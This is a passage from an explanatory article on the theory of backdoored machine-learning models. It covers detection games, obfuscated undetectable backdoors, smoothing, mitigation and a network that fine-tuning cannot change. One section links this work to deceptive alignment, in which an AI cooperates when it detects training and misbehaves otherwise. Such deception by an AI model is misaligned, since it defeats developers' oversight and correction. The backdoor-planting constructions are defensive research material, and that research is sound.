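1. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the function they received.
2. A prediction algorithm by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth uses these examples to predict the answer on the given input. With m − 1 correctly labelled examples, its error rate on a random input is at most d/m.
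3. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. If the vote contradicts the function's own answer, the defender raises the alarm.

If the function is the original, the majority is wrong with probability at most 2d/m. If it is backdoored, a batch of examples may include an input on which f and f* differ, but the batches are small enough that this happens with probability at most 1/5. Over many rounds, such batches almost never make a quarter or more of the votes wrong. The prediction algorithm's own errors do so with probability at most 4d/m. Averaging the two cases gives a failure rate of about 3d/m, which is less than 15dε. The proof relies here on the trigger being random, because the algorithm's error rate applies only to random inputs. An attacker who could choose x* would pick an input that the algorithm usually gets wrong.

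For a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε = 10^(−6), each round uses 200,000 examples, each prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time, and the defender's confidence is at least 98.5%. Reducing the risk from bad batches to one in a million takes about 2,800 rounds, or some 550 million examples.

No defence can do much better. The attacker takes d inputs on which F can produce every pattern, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The original function produces a random pattern on these inputs, and the attacker changes only its answer on x*. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender can only guess on any of the d − 1 rare inputs. This limits the confidence to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or 99.95% in the example. If ε were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the limit would be 50.05%.

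ARC estimates that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion weights, the theorem then guarantees 99% confidence only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. Learning algorithms often do better in practice than such bounds suggest, which would also help the defence.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't relearn the function. The defender draws one random function h from F, with probability proportional to

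P(h) · exp(−|h − f′|/ε).

Here f′ is the function the defender received, |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which h and f′ disagree, and P is a suitable starting distribution. The defender raises the alarm if h and f′ disagree on the given input. Since f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, swapping them changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e², or about 7. The attacker therefore has little influence over the draw. The failure rate grows by a factor of about log(1/(dε)), but it might be possible to approximate the draw with little computation by adding random noise to a network's weights.

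### Efficient learners can defend efficiently

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm takes exponential time. But if some efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples, the defender can use it instead, and the whole defence becomes efficient. This defence works as long as ε is smaller than one over a certain polynomial.

Defence can also be possible when the functions can't be learned. Christiano and colleagues consider 2^n functions whose values all come from coin flips, in an idealised setting where anyone can look up individual values. Nobody can learn such a function from a feasible number of examples. But any two functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f*, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm. The game becomes less trivial if each function's description can include one exceptional input with its own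 stored answer. The attacker then always has a valid move, but the defender can find the exception by reading the description.

### A backdoor hidden even from someone who holds the trigger

This last defence works because the defender can easily see the exception. If F contains all polynomial-size circuits, the attacker can obfuscate the exception. No efficient defender then does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist.

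The proof uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be punctured. A key K punctured at x* still gives the function's correct value everywhere except at x*, where the value looks like a coin flip to anyone who has only the punctured key. The tree construction described earlier has this property. To compute the value for 101, one keeps the right, left and right halves of the generator's outputs in turn. The key punctured at 101 consists of the three discarded halves. The first gives the values for all four inputs that begin with 0, the second gives those for 110 and 111, and the third gives the value for 100, but none of them leads to 101.

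The attacker's original function is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key K. The backdoored function is an obfuscated circuit with the punctured key and a stored answer for x* that is the opposite of the correct one. The two functions differ only on x*, one of 2^n inputs. The proof moves from one to the other in small steps.

| Stage | Key in the circuit | Answer on x* | Input given to the defender |
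|---|---|---|---|
| A | K | Correct | A fresh random input |
| B | K | Correct | x* |
| C | K punctured at x* | Correct, stored separately | x* |
| D | K punctured at x* | Wrong, stored separately | x* |

- **From A to B**, nothing changes from the defender's point of view. The attacker chose the circuit before the random draw of x*, so x* is just another random input.
- **From B to C**, the circuit changes but its function does not. After padding to equal size, iO makes the two obfuscated versions indistinguishable.
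- **From C to D**, one stored bit changes. Anyone with the punctured key, x* and a candidate bit could build the corresponding obfuscated circuit. An efficient test that separated C from D would therefore distinguish the correct value at x* from a coin flip, which would break the pseudorandom function.

An efficient defender can't detect any of these changes, so it can't distinguish A from D. This kind of proof is called a hybrid argument. A defender with unlimited time would still win almost every game. The VC dimension is at most the number of bits in a circuit's description, so for a million-bit circuit with 256 input bits, learning and voting would fail with probability below 10^(−69). A defender who knew K would also win, by computing the correct value at x* and comparing it with the circuit's answer.

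### Looking at how the answer came about

Some defences examine how the function computes its answer, without learning anything. Christiano and colleagues call them mechanistic, and their main example concerns decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, goes left or right depending on the bit, and ends at a leaf that contains the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random and no path checks the same bit twice, an input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k).

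The defender follows the input to its leaf and raises an alarm if the leaf is very deep. For example, if the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts an error rate of 1%, it raises the alarm at a depth of 17 or more. A random input reaches any one leaf that deep with probability below 1/100,000, so false alarms occur less than 1% of the time.

A backdoor almost always triggers the alarm, because x* can't reach a shallow leaf in both trees. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both the original tree and the backdoored one. If these two leaves have depths a and b, the inputs share at most a + b fixed bits, so they make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. For ε below 10^(−10), a + b must be at least 34. With probability above 99%, the leaf in the original tree has a depth of at most 16, so the leaf in the backdoored tree has a depth of at least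 18.

This defence takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no examples. Apparently, no one yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from uniformly random examples.

It is tempting to do something similar for logical formulas, by raising the alarm when a gate receives a combination of inputs that would be very rare for random data. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this method. The original function is x_n AND x_(n−1). With AND written as multiplication, the backdoored version for n = 4 is

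((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃, which differs from x₄x₃ only on the input 1110. For larger n, the formula continues in the same way, and the only exception is the input with n − 1 ones followed by a zero.

On random inputs, every gate in this formula receives each possible combination with probability at least 1/8. On the trigger, each OR gate that combines the running result with a new term receives a 1 and a 0, and each AND gate that follows receives two 1s. Each of these combinations is common on random inputs, although the whole sequence is rare. But in the multiplied-out version, the term x₁x₂…x_(n−1) is 1 with probability 2^(−(n−1)), so the exception is obvious. A defender might therefore rewrite a formula before checking it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for all polynomial-size formulas.

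### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues studied this game because of a worry that an advanced AI might learn to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training, and stop cooperating when those signs are missing. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, D is the training distribution, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. The training process plays the attacker. Developers can monitor a model while it runs, so it makes sense to look for the trigger when it arrives.

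ARC doubts that the defence in the theorem about unlimited defenders would carry over from the game to deceptive models. The value of ε should be small enough for the defence to work, because ordinary training would probably correct a deceptive model that disagreed with the cooperative one on much more than 1/d of the training inputs. But the trigger in the game is random, while a deceptive model's misbehaviour would depend on its own reasoning about its situation. Learning a new model from scratch might also reproduce the deception, because a similar learning process produced it. Methods that favour more "normal" functions have the same weakness if deceptive strategies are general and simple.

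A mechanistic defence might do better. If a model has a mechanism for working out whether it is in training, a monitor could look for unusual activity in that mechanism. But decision trees are very different from such a model, and there are few other examples.

The hybrid argument also applies only when the defender sees just the finished function. Developers of a real model can record all of its training, and ARC suggests that this record might make detection feasible even when the model is obfuscated, as the key K does in the game. But in the game one short key is enough for detection, and it is unclear what in a record of ordinary training would serve the same purpose. ARC proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations, or in which the original function must come from a dataset.

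### Averaging over nearby inputs

The game doesn't cover the bank's customers, who alter their own loan applications instead of drawing them at random. For small alterations of this kind, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence called smoothing. The user adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, then

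- moving the input by a distance r changes the smoothed output by at most (e√2/σ)·r, or about 3.8r/σ, and
- smoothing raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is now the number of inputs and L is the most that the true function can change per unit of distance.

The bound on sensitivity holds for every model, even one designed maliciously. The bound on the error assumes that the inputs are uniform over some region and that the true function is smooth. Users who doubt these assumptions can still smooth the model and measure its accuracy on fresh examples.

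With a million inputs, L = 0.00003 and an average error of 0.1 before smoothing, noise with σ = 3.2 raises the bound on the error to about 0.3, but it also prevents any alteration of length 0.2 or less from changing the output by more than about 0.25. The key for the cosine network in the earlier example has length 20, a hundred times as long. Noise strong enough to protect against a change that long would destroy most of that network's original predictions, since a random shift of length ½ already makes its features almost unrelated to their original values.

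The user therefore has to know roughly how large the alterations are. An attacker who knows σ can plan larger ones, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a signature backdoor with an error-correcting code would survive a limited amount of noise.

Smoothing also fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers on a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The seller could have secretly chosen people whose returns always pass. If the model gives the wrong answer on all inputs close to one of these people's returns, the average is wrong too, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

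### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Their alternative is to query the model only on random inputs, far from any the attacker is likely to have targeted. The researcher Or Zamir compared this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea goes back to work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, including 20 + 30. To correct that answer, we pick a random number such as 57. We use the program to compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. We then use it to compute 77 + 73, which gives 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if we repeat this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even though we don't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

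To apply this to models, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues first define what it means to remove a backdoor. The corrected answers must be nearly the same as those of a clean model that depends only on the data, whatever the suspect model was. Some corrected answers may be wrong, but the attacker must have almost no influence over which ones. The suspect model has to be accurate on average, which the user can check with labelled examples. Security depends on an assumption about the true function, which the attacker doesn't control.

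In one case, the true function is close to linear and the inputs are uniform over a bounded convex region of n-dimensional space. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the user

1. picks a random point x in the region and draws the line from x* through x to the boundary,
2. picks another point x′ on this line, in such a way that x′ on its own is also uniformly distributed over the region,
3. asks the model for its answers at x and x′ and extends the straight line through them back to x*, and
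4. repeats this many times and takes the median.

Each query is a uniformly random input, so the model is probably accurate on it, even if the attacker has corrupted everything near x*. Picking x′ uniformly along the line would not work, because if the region is a ball centred at x*, half of the points picked this way would lie within half the radius, where only 2^(−n) of the ball's volume is.

The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the user needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n of them. However, the method loses precision because it magnifies errors in the model's answers. In a ball of radius 1 with 100 dimensions, random points typically lie about 0.99 from the centre, and two of them differ in distance by about 0.01. If the model's answers at distances of 0.98 and 0.99 are wrong by 0.001 in opposite directions, the extended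 line is wrong by about 0.2 at the centre. In general, the error grows in proportion to n. Another version of the method, for data with only harmless noise, reduces this growth to about n^(9/10) and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

The same method works for polynomials of degree k, with k + 1 points on each line, but errors can grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k. For cubic functions of 784 inputs, that factor is about 3.5 × 10^11, so the model would have to be extremely precise.

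### Rebuilding the whole model

A defence can sometimes produce an entire clean model instead of one safe answer at a time. Here the inputs are n random values of +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of subsets of the inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the true function is close to a Fourier-heavy one, in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size.

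1. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the suspect model and lists all the parities that have large weights in it.
2. The user estimates the weight of each listed parity from fresh labelled examples, without using the model.
3. The new model is the sum of the listed parities with these weights.

The suspect model contributes only the list, which its maker can't influence. If both the model and the Fourier-heavy function have an average squared error of at most (τ/6)², each parity's weight differs between them by at most τ/3. A parity that belongs on the list then has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and every other parity has at most τ/3. Every sufficiently accurate model therefore leads to the same list, with or without a backdoor. The new model's distribution is statistically close to that of a clean one, so even a tester with unlimited time could hardly tell which suspect model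 it came from.

This can take much less computation than training a new model. Suppose the true function depends on 10 unknown inputs out of 1,000. There are about 10^23 possible sets of 10 inputs, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn functions of about log n unknown inputs from random examples. With access to a suspect model, the new method takes polynomial time. But τ is about 0.002 here, and the theorem applies only if the suspect model is wrong on fewer than about one input in 38 million. Checking that error rate alone would take tens of millions of labelled examples.

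No such method can work for every kind of data. If the true function has no structure, the model's answers on some inputs give no information about others, and querying it is no better than collecting more examples. Images and text aren't uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that their labels are close to linear or Fourier-heavy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work for real models.

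### When repairing an answer is easier than detecting an attack

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection and mitigation as defences against inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model. A defence by detection has to flag these inputs, while a defence by mitigation has to answer them well but doesn't need to detect them. Both must still work on ordinary inputs.

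For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent. Mitigation makes detection possible because a defender who can compute a reliable label can compare it with the model's label and flag any disagreement. This comparison doesn't work for tasks such as writing text, where two good answers to the same input can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that certain advanced cryptographic tools exist.

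Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss extended this work in the October 2026 revision of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025). They proved that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. This fits experiments in which language models became more robust when they had more time to compute an answer. For classification, they found that if the attacker has quadratically more computing power than the defender, every learnable task has either a defence or an attack that fools all defenders in the class. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2025), Gluch and colleagues proved a related result in which a watermark is a third possibility. They also showed that tasks with a bounded VC dimension allow a defence against all attackers, so a simple enough class of functions favours the defender,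 as it does in the backdoor game.

### Controlling the random numbers

A client can prevent some backdoors during training. For the cosine network, though, a proof of correct training isn't enough unless it also covers the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to solve this problem.

- The client supplies the random numbers along with the data.
- The trainer proves that the numbers came from an honest random source.
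- Several servers produce the numbers together, and at least one of them is honest.

In a simple version of the joint method, each server picks a random string and publishes a sealed commitment to it. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them into one, which has a 1 wherever an odd number of the strings have a 1. If at least one string is truly random and independent of the others, the result is truly random too. The commitments stop the last server from choosing its string after seeing the rest.

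Combined with a proof of correct training, this would prevent the planted directions and the planted signs, because the trainer could no longer shape the first layer. It would also rule out a signature verifier, provided that the agreed training method doesn't add one. It would not rule out a trigger that somebody put in the training data.

Such proofs currently require far more computation than the training itself, and they help only a client who can specify the training method. A client who hires a company for its expertise has no agreed method to check the training against. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case open.

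### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a client who trains a finished network a little further can completely fail to destroy an unknown backdoor. Any network can be rewritten as one that computes the same function but that gradient descent leaves unchanged, for every loss function and every set of training examples. The rewritten network is only a constant factor larger and has one more layer.

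The proof uses networks of threshold units, which output 0 or 1. The builder places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output a, b and c, the final unit outputs 1 when

a + b + c ≥ 3/2.

Changing a weight in one copy can affect only that copy's output, so the majority of the three stays the same. Slightly changing a weight in the final unit also makes no difference, because the three copies always give the same output and their sum is therefore 0 or 3. Any cut-off between those values gives the same answer. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight by itself, so it is zero. Changing two copies at once could alter the output, but gradient descent changes no weights when the gradient is zero.

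The result is less surprising for threshold units than it would be for the smoother units of most modern networks, because most tiny changes to a threshold unit's weights don't change its output. The three copies also make the network insensitive to large changes in any single weight.

A signature verifier often survives further training even without this trick. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, so the training examples contain none and the verifier rejects every one. If the verifier's last unit is a threshold or a ReLU, its weights then have no effect on the loss, and gradient descent doesn't change them.

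The theorem shows that a malicious builder can make fine-tuning useless, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning fails on ordinary networks. The trick is easy to spot, because fine-tuning changes none of the weights and the network contains three identical parts. A client can get around it by training a new network on the old one's outputs for ordinary inputs, as the learn-and-vote defence does. But this takes much of the computation that the client paid somebody else to do.
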